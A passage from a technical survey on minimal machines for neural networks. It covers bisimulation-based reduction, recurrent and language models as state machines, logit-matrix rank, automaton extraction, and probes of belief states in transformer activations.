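The smallest network is hard to find in general, so one can settle for merging units that obviously have the same value. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts bisimulation for this purpose. Two units in the same layer are equivalent if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each equivalence class of the previous layer. This resembles the Kemeny–Snell condition for Markov chains, except that it sums incoming weights instead of outgoing probabilities.

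Suppose two first-layer units are equivalent, so they always have the same value. If one second-layer unit receives these values with weights 1 and 3, and another receives them with weights 2 and 2, both get four times the common value. These second-layer units are also equivalent if their biases and other inputs agree. When equivalent units are merged, the new unit keeps their common bias and total incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. The result is a network with the same activation functions, so the class of such networks is closed under these quotients.

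The algorithm works like Moore's method for automata. It starts with one class for all units of a layer that share a bias and an activation function, and splits any class whose members have different incoming totals from some class of the previous layer. This produces the coarsest bisimulation, and therefore a unique quotient, in time

$$O\big(\hat n\,(m + n\log n)\big)$$

for a network with $n$ units and $m$ connections that reduces to $\hat n$ units.

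The quotient is unique for the given network, but it need not be the smallest network with the same function. In the tanh example at the start of this section, the algorithm merges the first two units and stops at

$$5\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(-x-1),$$

because the remaining units have biases 1 and −1. It has no rule for sign changes, so it keeps two units where one is enough. If the function is already written as $6\tanh(x+1)$, the algorithm returns that network unchanged. The two quotients have the same behaviour but different sizes. For similar reasons, the algorithm does not merge ReLU units that differ only in scale, or remove units whose outgoing weights cancel when they merge.

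Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which the biases and incoming totals of merged units can differ by up to $\delta$. As with the three coins of the previous section, there may be no unique coarsest grouping. Prabhakar bounds the error from merging, but the bound grows quickly with depth. For activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, each layer can multiply it by twice the number of units in the widest layer times the largest weight. With 100 units per layer and weights of up to 0.1, that is a factor of 20.

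## Recurrent networks and language models as state machines

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next. That vector is a state, so the theory of minimal machines applies to recurrent networks more directly than to feedforward ones. With $z_t$ as the input at time $t$, the network follows the rules

$$x_t = F(x_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

If the network always starts in the same state, the factorization proof of uniqueness applies without change. Grigoryeva and Ortega study networks whose input signal has no beginning, for which the proof needs an extra condition.

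### Inputs without a beginning

If someone has pressed the desk lamp's button infinitely often, the number of presses is neither odd nor even, so the input history doesn't determine whether the lamp is on. Grigoryeva and Ortega therefore require the *echo state property*, which means that each infinite input history fits only one sequence of states. For bounded inputs and states, a linear network has this property exactly when all eigenvalues of its update matrix are below 1 in absolute value, a condition that the Fibonacci system does not meet.

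The matching condition on the behaviour is the *input forgetting property*. Let $H(w)$ be the output after the infinite history $w$. For any two histories $u$ and $v$ and any later inputs $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, the distance between

$$H(u\,z_1\ldots z_t) \quad\text{and}\quad H(v\,z_1\ldots z_t)$$

must go to zero as $t$ grows. Two lamps that start in opposite states fail this test, because they stay opposite through any number of presses.

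The canonical realization theorem states that every behaviour with the forgetting property has a canonical realization, provided that its outputs depend only on past inputs and in the same way at all times. The states are the Myhill–Nerode classes of infinite histories, and any two canonical realizations are isomorphic. The proof uses the forgetting property to show that this machine has only one state sequence for each input history. If a state sequence fits the inputs, then for every $t$ its present state is the class of some history whose last $t$ inputs are the actual ones. The earlier inputs in that history may differ from the actual ones, but their effect on the outputs vanishes as $t$ grows, so the state must be the class of the actual history.

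Strictly, this argument needs the effect to vanish at a common rate for all possible older parts. When all inputs are zero, the states of the network $x_t = \tfrac12x_{t-1}+z_t$ could always have been zero, but they could also have been …, 8, 4, 2, 1. For linear networks, Grigoryeva and Ortega rule out the second sequence by allowing only bounded sequences.

Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that dropping the unreachable states of a network with the behaviour and merging its equivalent states produces the same machine as the construction from histories.

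### When the canonical machine is not a network

The quotient of a linear network is again a linear network, but other kinds of network have no such guarantee. Suppose that a network has two tanh units, which ignore the previous state, and that its output is their sum:

$$y_t = \tanh(z_t) + \tanh(2z_t).$$

The network's reachable states lie on a curve in the plane, and no two of them have the same output. The canonical realization therefore has a one-dimensional state space, because it can store $y_t$ as its state. But a tanh network with this behaviour needs at least two units, because Sussmann's theorem implies that one unit can't produce the sum.

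A canonical realization built from the behaviour alone can also have infinitely many dimensions. For example, the linear response 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... decays fast enough to have the forgetting property, but its Hankel matrix has infinite rank.

The quotient may be difficult to compute even when it is small. Grigoryeva and Ortega show that part of the reduction happens automatically when the output is a weighted sum of the state's components and only those weights are fitted, with a penalty on their size. Any part of the weight vector perpendicular to all the reachable states adds to the penalty without changing an output, so the best fit has no such part. This removes unreachable directions but does not merge indistinguishable states.

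### Minimality among networks of one kind

One can instead keep the form of the network fixed and ask for the fewest neurons. Defourneau and Petreczky (2019), in *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, do this for networks in continuous time,

$$\dot{x} = \sigma(Ax+Bu), \qquad y = Cx,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each component separately and the input $u$ takes one of $K$ values. For each neuron and each input value, they add a variable equal to what $\sigma$ would give for that neuron under that input. Since the derivative of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$, each new variable changes at a rate that is a polynomial in the others. A tanh network with $n$ neurons thus becomes a polynomial system with $n(K+1)$ variables. Other activation functions can lead to a *rational system*, whose rules are fractions of polynomials.

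Rational systems have an algebraic version of Kalman's theorem. It replaces the rank of the Hankel matrix with a count taken over the functions obtained from the outputs and their derivatives, namely the largest number of these functions that satisfy no polynomial relation. If the rational system built from a network is minimal, the network has the fewest neurons possible with its activation function, because a smaller network would give a smaller rational system.

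For tanh networks with more than one input value, however, this test never succeeds. The identity

$$\tanh(s+c) = \frac{\tanh s+\tanh c}{1+\tanh s\,\tanh c}$$

relates the variables that belong to the same neuron, so the larger system always contains redundant ones. Keeping only one added variable per neuron repairs the test, since the identity gives the rest.

Defourneau and Petreczky use a two-neuron network to illustrate observability, and it also shows that an observable network need not be minimal:

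$$\dot{x}_1 = \sigma(x_2+u), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \sigma(x_1+u), \qquad y=x_1.$$

Different starting states lead to different outputs. But if both neurons start at zero, as they do in the example, they remain equal, and the single neuron $\dot{x}=\sigma(x+u)$ behaves the same way.

A minimal network that passes the test need not be unique. In 1993, Francesca Albertini and Sontag proved that, under weak conditions on the weights, two continuous-time networks with the same behaviour have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to the order of the neurons and changes of sign. This uniqueness result matches the one for feedforward tanh networks.

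### Language models and the logit matrix

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. Most current models are transformers, which keep the earlier text available instead of compressing it into a fixed-size state. One can still ask how large a state would be needed to reproduce their behaviour.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study this question with a table of *logits*, here logarithms of probabilities with their average subtracted. If $\Sigma$ is the set of tokens, the logit of token $z$ after history $h$ is

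$$L(z\mid h) = \log P(z\mid h) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\log P(z'\mid h).$$

The *softmax* function turns logits back into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. The *extended logit matrix* has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a next token $z$. The entry in row $h$ and column $(f,z)$ is $L(z\mid hf)$, the logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$.

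Two histories have the same row exactly when they give the same probabilities to all continuations, so each distinct row corresponds to one predictive state. But the rank of the logit matrix can differ greatly from that of a Hankel matrix of probabilities, because adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities. For example, suppose a process emits 0s and 1s, and the odds of a 1 start out even, double after each 1 and halve after each 0. The logits depend linearly on $d$, the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. The logit matrix has rank 2, although the process has infinitely many predictive states and its Hankel matrix of probabilities has infinite rank.

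The matching machine is an *input-switched affine network*, or ISAN, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the time-varying version, the state is a vector $x_t$ of dimension $d$, and

$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}.$$

The model draws a token from the softmax and then multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model for texts of length $T$ can be written this way with a $d$-dimensional state exactly when, for every $t$, the logit matrix for histories of length $t$ and futures that fit in the remaining text has rank at most $d$. If the matrices cannot depend on position, dimension $Td$ is enough, since the state can have a separate block for each position.

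Before the softmax, an ISAN is a weighted automaton with several outputs, so the earlier uniqueness proof also applies to it. If the state's dimension at each position equals the rank there, the model is unique up to a change of coordinates at each position. Subtracting the average logit matters here because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### The measured rank of language models

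The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled parts of it. For their main measurements, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text and kept 50 likely next tokens for each future. They tested OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The singular values roughly follow a power law, $\sigma_i \approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above ½ for most of the other trained models. The sum of the squares $i^{-2\alpha}$ converges only if $\alpha$ is greater than ½, and in that case, for any given relative error, some fixed rank is enough however large the matrix. If $\alpha$ is less than ½, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

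OLMo-1b has an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so the low rank does not come from the architecture alone. The final layer of a language model limits the rank of the columns with an empty future, but it places no useful limit on the rank for longer futures. In OLMo-1b, the error of a low-rank approximation drops sharply early in training and then rises slowly. Weighted sums of histories that nearly cancel in one trained model's matrix also tend to nearly cancel in another's, much more often than chance would predict.

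An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold of ½. In a very large matrix, the relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences, falls like $r^{-0.036}$. Halving the error would take over 200 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the samples grow. If it fell below ½ for the full matrix, no fixed rank would be enough.

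Singular values that follow a power law also have no clear gap at which to truncate. With this exponent, the 100th and 101st singular values differ by about half a percent, so the number of dimensions kept depends on the chosen tolerance. Small changes in the matrix can greatly change which directions truncation keeps.

Moreover, a low-rank matrix need not correspond to any machine. The logit of $z$ after a given text appears in the matrix once for each way to split the text into a history and a future, and an approximation may give these entries different values. The same problem arose for linear systems, where the nearest low-rank matrix was usually not a Hankel matrix. The measurements therefore show that relatively few numbers summarize a good part of what the sampled histories imply about the sampled futures, but they do not identify a smallest model.

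### Learning a model from its logits

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that approximately low logit rank can still be enough for learning. Random samples of text are not enough for an efficient algorithm, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode a "noisy parity": whether the number of 1s at a secret set of positions is odd or even, with the answer sometimes flipped. Researchers widely believe that finding the secret positions from random examples is intractable. The algorithm is therefore allowed to choose any text and query the model for the logits of the next token.

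Like L*, the algorithm keeps a list of histories that stand for states and a list of futures that serve as tests. It writes the row of each new history as a weighted sum of the rows in its list and checks the resulting predictions on futures drawn from the model. If a prediction fails, the future that exposed the error becomes a new test. Each new test reveals a new direction in a $d$-dimensional space, so this can happen only about $d$ times at each position, up to logarithmic factors. Updating the weights one token at a time could make them grow exponentially, so the algorithm solves for the weights at all positions together, with a fixed limit on their size.

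The theorem assumes that a rank-$d$ matrix matches the model's logits with average error $\varepsilon$ over histories and futures drawn from the model. The algorithm then runs in polynomial time and produces a model whose total variation distance from the original is at most a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, $d$, the number of tokens and the text length. This bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. In OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of only about $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank.

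A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 model from TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories. The learned model generated text about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The algorithm does not aim for the smallest model, since its output need not be an ISAN of dimension $d$ even when the original is one.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

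When a network has learned a regular language, its canonical minimal model is a finite automaton, and researchers have tried to extract that automaton from the network's states since the early 1990s. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Lee Giles and colleagues clustered nearby state vectors and treated each cluster as one state. This often recovered the right automaton for small artificial languages. In 1996 Mike Casey proved that a network that robustly models a regular language must organize its state space to match the automaton. Part of this follows from the Myhill–Nerode argument, because prefixes with different accepted continuations must lead to different states in any machine that recognizes the language.

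*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler method on networks that must report whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which is the lamp's task. It runs the network on many sequences and assigns two sequences to the same state if they lead to the same vector. Extending both sequences with the same input again leads to a shared vector, so the arrows are well defined. The resulting automaton describes how the network works and may have redundant states, which Moore's method would merge.

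Clustering vectors that are merely close is less safe, because the same input may send two vectors in one cluster to different clusters, and the choice of clusters depends on a tolerance. Other methods avoid clustering by running L* on the network with a substitute for the teacher.

Recent work extends extraction to harder cases. Network inputs are often vectors of real numbers, so the alphabet is infinite. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata whose arrows are labelled with sets of inputs instead of single letters. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* extracts machines that rewrite one string as another. It aims to produce an accurate machine rather than explain an existing network, so it changes the network's architecture and training to make extraction easier.

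### Compressing state-space layers

Some language models contain *state-space layers*, which pass their input through a linear system like Kalman's. The network as a whole is nonlinear, but an engineer can compute each layer's Hankel singular values and shrink the layer by balanced truncation.

This works best if the singular values fall quickly. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) trains networks with a penalty that encourages this. After training, each layer keeps enough dimensions to retain a fixed share, such as 99%, of the sum of its singular values. A layer with singular values 1, 0.1, 0.005 and 0.001 would keep two dimensions. The bound for balanced truncation would then limit the error in that layer's output to 0.012 times the size of its input.

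Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, truncate the layers during training instead. Networks that start large and shrink this way perform better than networks trained at the smaller size from the start. A small state can therefore be enough for a task even when the network has to start out larger to learn to use it well.

Both methods evaluate a layer by its own output. If later layers do not use part of that output, the dimensions that produce that part are redundant, but this cannot be detected from the layer's singular values.

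In Mamba-2, a newer type of state-space model, the state update depends on the current input, so the Gramians have no simple formula. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) estimates them by running the model on four sequences of 1,024 tokens and measuring how strongly the inputs affect each direction of the state and how strongly that direction affects the layer's output. *GHOST* (2026) scores each component of the state by how much it varies and how strongly it affects the current output. It leaves out the component's effect on later outputs, on the grounds that this effect decays exponentially.

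*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) applies the same idea to trained deep networks in general. It measures how much each layer's activations vary and how strongly they affect the network's final output through the later layers. All three estimates depend on the chosen data. A direction looks unreachable if no input in the sample uses it, even if other inputs would, so at best the reduced model is minimal for inputs like those in the sample.

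## What trained networks have been found to contain

A network that reproduces a behaviour exactly must distinguish any two histories with different futures. Researchers have tested whether trained networks do this by comparing the continuations a network allows after different histories. They have also searched for the states of minimal models in a network's *activations*, the numbers its units compute as it processes an input.

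### Comparing continuations

Checking that a language model's most likely next token is legal can reveal very little about whether the model has learned a game or a map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. A model that ignores the history and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in over 99% of states, because few columns are full.

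The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test, since two states with the same legal next moves may differ on longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed by the model if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state of the true automaton, and the model passes if it allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states. It compares the shortest continuations that separate them in the model and in the automaton, meaning those allowed after one history but not the other. *Recall* is the share of the automaton's separating continuations that also separate the histories in the model. *Precision* is the share of the model's separating continuations that also separate the histories in the automaton.

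An automaton with redundant states would pass the compression test, because copies of a state allow the same continuations. A failure therefore means the model's behaviour is wrong, not that its state is larger than necessary.

The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence starts with the origin and the destination, so the state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The researchers trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, or on random walks:

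| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the last column, a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 10% of the time. Without these detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

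The first model's low recall is partly due to its training data, since even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would reject most roundabout ones, although they are legal. The training data doesn't explain the model's low compression score, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver got there. However, the compression test is strict. A pair of histories fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other.

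When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so random slips alone don't explain the model's errors. Yet a linear function of the model's last-layer activations identified the current intersection 99% of the time, which shows that a network can contain the right state without using it consistently.

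Language models of the time had similar problems with logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle with three people but had a compression score of only 0.21. The highest score among the eight models tested was 0.53.

### Learning new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the state when they learn a new task. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled histories, and checked how it labelled other histories. A network that generalizes from the state should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and often different labels to histories that lead to different states.

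One task has five positions on a line and the commands "left", "right" and "stay". "Left" is illegal in position 1 and "right" is illegal in position 5. Every network's most likely next command was always legal, but a model that always predicted "stay" would achieve this too. The networks were also scored from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect) on whether they treated command sequences alike when they led to the same position, and differently when they led to different positions. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

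The networks tended to confuse states that have the same legal next tokens. For example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three commands, but two "left" commands in a row are legal from position 3 and not from position 2. Moore's method groups states the same way after its first round, before longer strings separate them. In the board game Othello, networks trained further to output the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

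Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions ($R^2 > 0.9999$). They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces. The predicted forces followed a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas made physical sense. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

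These tests measure how a network generalizes during further training. They leave open whether its states already contain distinctions that the new outputs ignore.

Park and Choi (2026) propose in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* that language models reuse an internal component for all inputs they treat alike. In their experiments, models learned a broad rule about remainders and often applied it to a subtype of numbers missing from the examples. When the models later learned that this subtype was an exception, some of their correct predictions for other numbers also changed. A shared component would explain this, but the experiments examined only outputs, so they did not locate one.

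### Tracking state over long inputs

Faithfulness can also fail simply because the input is long. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving a model a list of updates to variables and asking for their final values. At the easiest of its four levels, variables keep their first value. At the second they can be set to new constants, at the third a constant can be added to their current value modulo some number, and at the hardest they can swap values.

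When the number of variables and possible values is fixed, the minimal automaton is finite at every level. The levels differ in how the updates combine, not in the number of states. The desk lamp has only two states but belongs to the third level because each press adds 1 modulo 2. The paper proves that an idealized transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can handle the first three levels. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it cannot track any finite automaton beyond those levels.

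The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, solved the first three levels at every length. With swaps, the best of these recurrent networks stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Transformers eventually lost accuracy on longer lists even at the easiest level, and did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

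Four leading proprietary models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well at the first two levels. Their accuracy at the other two fell to chance as inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, so their behaviour at these lengths does not match that of the minimal automaton.

### Beliefs in the activations

A predictor of a hidden Markov model can use beliefs about the model's hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these beliefs in the residual stream of small transformers. The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

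The main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three symbols. Suppose the process stays in its hidden state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the symbol that belongs to its current state with probability 0.85, and otherwise one of the other symbols. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states updates them to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 after seeing A, and to about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 after seeing A and then B. Each such set of probabilities is a belief, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible histories form a fractal.

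Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then used linear regression, with a constant term, to estimate the correct beliefs from its 64-dimensional activations. The estimates closely reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training and remained good on histories left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the pattern disappeared, so the regression was not simply fitting a shape to high-dimensional data.

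Linear regression is a suitable test here because it succeeds whichever coordinates the network uses for its state.

For Mess3, different beliefs also give different probabilities for the next symbol, so accurate prediction already requires much of this structure. A stronger test uses a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and then starts again. If an observer knows that the first random bit has just appeared, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But the continuation 00 has probability ½ if the first bit was 0, and is impossible if it was 1.

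This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols. No single layer contained all of these distinctions, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to recover the beliefs.

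The theory does not require a transformer to represent beliefs linearly, because a transformer can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the random-bits task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. So it seems that training tends to produce the linear representation. The processes studied had at most five hidden states, and the experiments did not test whether the networks use these representations.

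### Linear states with no finite classical counterpart

Some processes, such as the probability clock, have a small linear model but no finite hidden Markov model. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on two processes of this kind. They take their terms from physics because a single quantum bit can generate one of the processes, the *Bloch Walk*, but the data and the networks are classical.

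The state of the Bloch Walk is a point $(x,z)$ in a disc of radius 1. With their settings, the process emits the token 0 with probability

$$P(0)=\frac{1+cz}{4}, \qquad c\approx 0.27,$$

and the state then becomes

$$z'=\frac{z+c}{1+cz}, \qquad x'=\frac{-0.96\,x}{1+cz}.$$

Token 1 follows the same rules with $-c$ in place of $c$, and tokens 2 and 3 follow the same rules with $x$ and $z$ exchanged. Before the division, each update is linear in $1$, $x$ and $z$, so a linear model needs only three dimensions. The other process, the Moon process, also has a three-dimensional linear model, but no quantum system of finite dimension can generate it.

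A linear map recovered the states of these models from the trained networks' activations. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between the recovered states with the correct angles and found $R^2$ values of 0.99 to 1.00. For classical models whose state depends only on the last three tokens, the values were 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. These classical models give many pairs of histories either the same state or completely unrelated states, however similar the predictions for the two histories are. Their poor fit therefore does not rule out other classical approximations.

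For the Bloch Walk, accurate prediction of the next token nearly guarantees the good fit. A network's last layer computes its logits as a linear function of its activations, and here

$$\log\frac{P(0)}{P(1)}=\log\frac{1+cz}{1-cz}\approx 2cz,$$

with an error of less than 3%. The difference between two logits thus gives $z$, and the other two tokens give $x$ in the same way. The result shows that the network has the three-dimensional linear state available, but it is weaker evidence of stored information about the distant future than the random-bits experiment.

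In August 2026, Cifuentes wrote that no previous experiment had found linear transducers in the hidden layers of modern models. This overlooks the experiments by Riechers and colleagues, at least for processes without actions. They found the states of linear models, but did not study systems that respond to different actions or test whether the networks update their states by the same rules as the linear model.

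### Processes with several parts

When a process consists of several independent parts, its smallest linear model can be much larger than the representation a network needs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. They encoded each combination of the five outputs as a single token, so nothing in the data identified the separate parts.

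Each of the five parts has a three-dimensional linear model. A linear model of the whole needs $3^5=243$ dimensions, one of which is constant. A network that represents beliefs about each part separately needs only two dimensions per part, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. If the transformer had represented beliefs in the full linear space, 135 dimensions would have been needed to account for the same share.

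The network can use fewer dimensions because it isn't restricted to linear updates. The factored form also suits its output layer, because the probabilities of independent parts multiply, which makes each logit a sum of one term per part.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer does not know which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about different parts become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each part no longer gives the best predictions. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later expanded them again to improve their predictions. Partway through training, a network may therefore use a small, slightly unfaithful model instead of a larger faithful one. This conclusion assumes that variance reliably indicates which directions the network uses, but a direction with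 little variance can still affect its outputs.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to two interacting transducers, each receiving the other's outputs as inputs. A transformer learned to predict the combined sequence. Linear maps recovered the correct belief about each transducer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these beliefs. They inserted the belief from a different history into the part of the activations that represents one transducer, and left the other belief unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that the new combination of beliefs implies. This is stronger evidence than a linear readout, which also found the right intersections in the Manhattan models, but they note that the method did not work well for every process.

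Hiding part of the data can make the minimal predictor larger. A predictor uses outputs as evidence, and without them it may have to track correlations between parts. In an ordinary automaton, by contrast, ignoring an output can only merge states. In another pair of transducers, the beliefs needed 8 dimensions when all outputs were visible and about 22 when one transducer's outputs were hidden. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained networks rose from 16 to 27 on average.

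Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two transducers in a feedback loop can produce any joint process of two sequences, so a process may have several factored descriptions. They do not determine which of these a transformer learns. Their transducers respond to inputs but have ordinary hidden states with nonnegative probabilities. Neither they nor Riechers and colleagues studied a process that has inputs but no finite classical model.

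### Different mechanisms for the same behaviour

A minimal machine determines which histories a faithful network may treat alike, but not how the network computes the state. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learn for adding numbers modulo a fixed number. Both place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face.

To add 7 and 9 modulo 12, the *clock* algorithm adds their angles and arrives at 4. For this it has to multiply coordinates, since

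$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two positions instead. The average of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, and the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. Identifying the pair of slices requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute because $|u|=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. The average is uninformative for numbers opposite each other on the circle, such as 5 and 11, because their positions cancel. Networks can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers have different spacings.

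*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 14, for example, is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and 5. In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about $59/15\approx3.93$ apart. Other groups have other spacings, and together the groups single out one answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

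The two papers can both be right. The networks combine the two inputs differently, but they can still share a coarser description that covers only groups of neurons and the answers each group makes more likely. Whether they have "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description must preserve, just as the minimal model of a machine depends on which outputs it must reproduce.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found two mechanisms in transformers that track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. Some networks combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Others first compute whether the total rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible orders. They then use a process like the first to find the correct order among the rest. The minimal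 automaton is the same for both and has one state for each order, or 120 for five objects. But networks of the first kind tended to learn faster and generalize better to longer sequences, so networks that behave the same at the training lengths can behave differently at longer ones.

A single network can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its outputs, and one such part could have several logical interpretations. They also started from possible algorithms and looked for their intermediate values in the activations. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit it in more than one place. Interventions on the activations did not always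 single out one explanation, because the competing explanations also passed the usual causal tests.

### When outputs determine the representation

Under stronger assumptions, two networks with equal outputs must have the same last-layer representation up to a change of coordinates. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Their theorem covers networks that turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, have a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$, and give $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$. Most language models have this form.

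Choose a reference output $y_0$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If $f(x)$ has $k$ dimensions, we can choose $k$ further outputs and collect these equations into the form $Lf(x)=\ell(x)$. The rows of the matrix $L$ are the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$, and $\ell(x)$ depends only on the output probabilities. A second network of the same dimension with the same probabilities satisfies $\tilde L\tilde f(x)=\ell(x)$. If both matrices are invertible for some choice of outputs, then

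$$\tilde f(x)=\tilde L^{-1}Lf(x).$$

The argument resembles the proof that minimal linear systems are unique. Invertibility of $L$ corresponds to observability, because it ensures that different vectors give different output probabilities. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where networks can compute the same last-layer representation in different ways.

It also requires exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have arbitrarily similar output distributions and still have representations that are far from linearly related. They measured the similarity of distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to the usual training objective, so two networks can both be almost optimal and have quite different representations.

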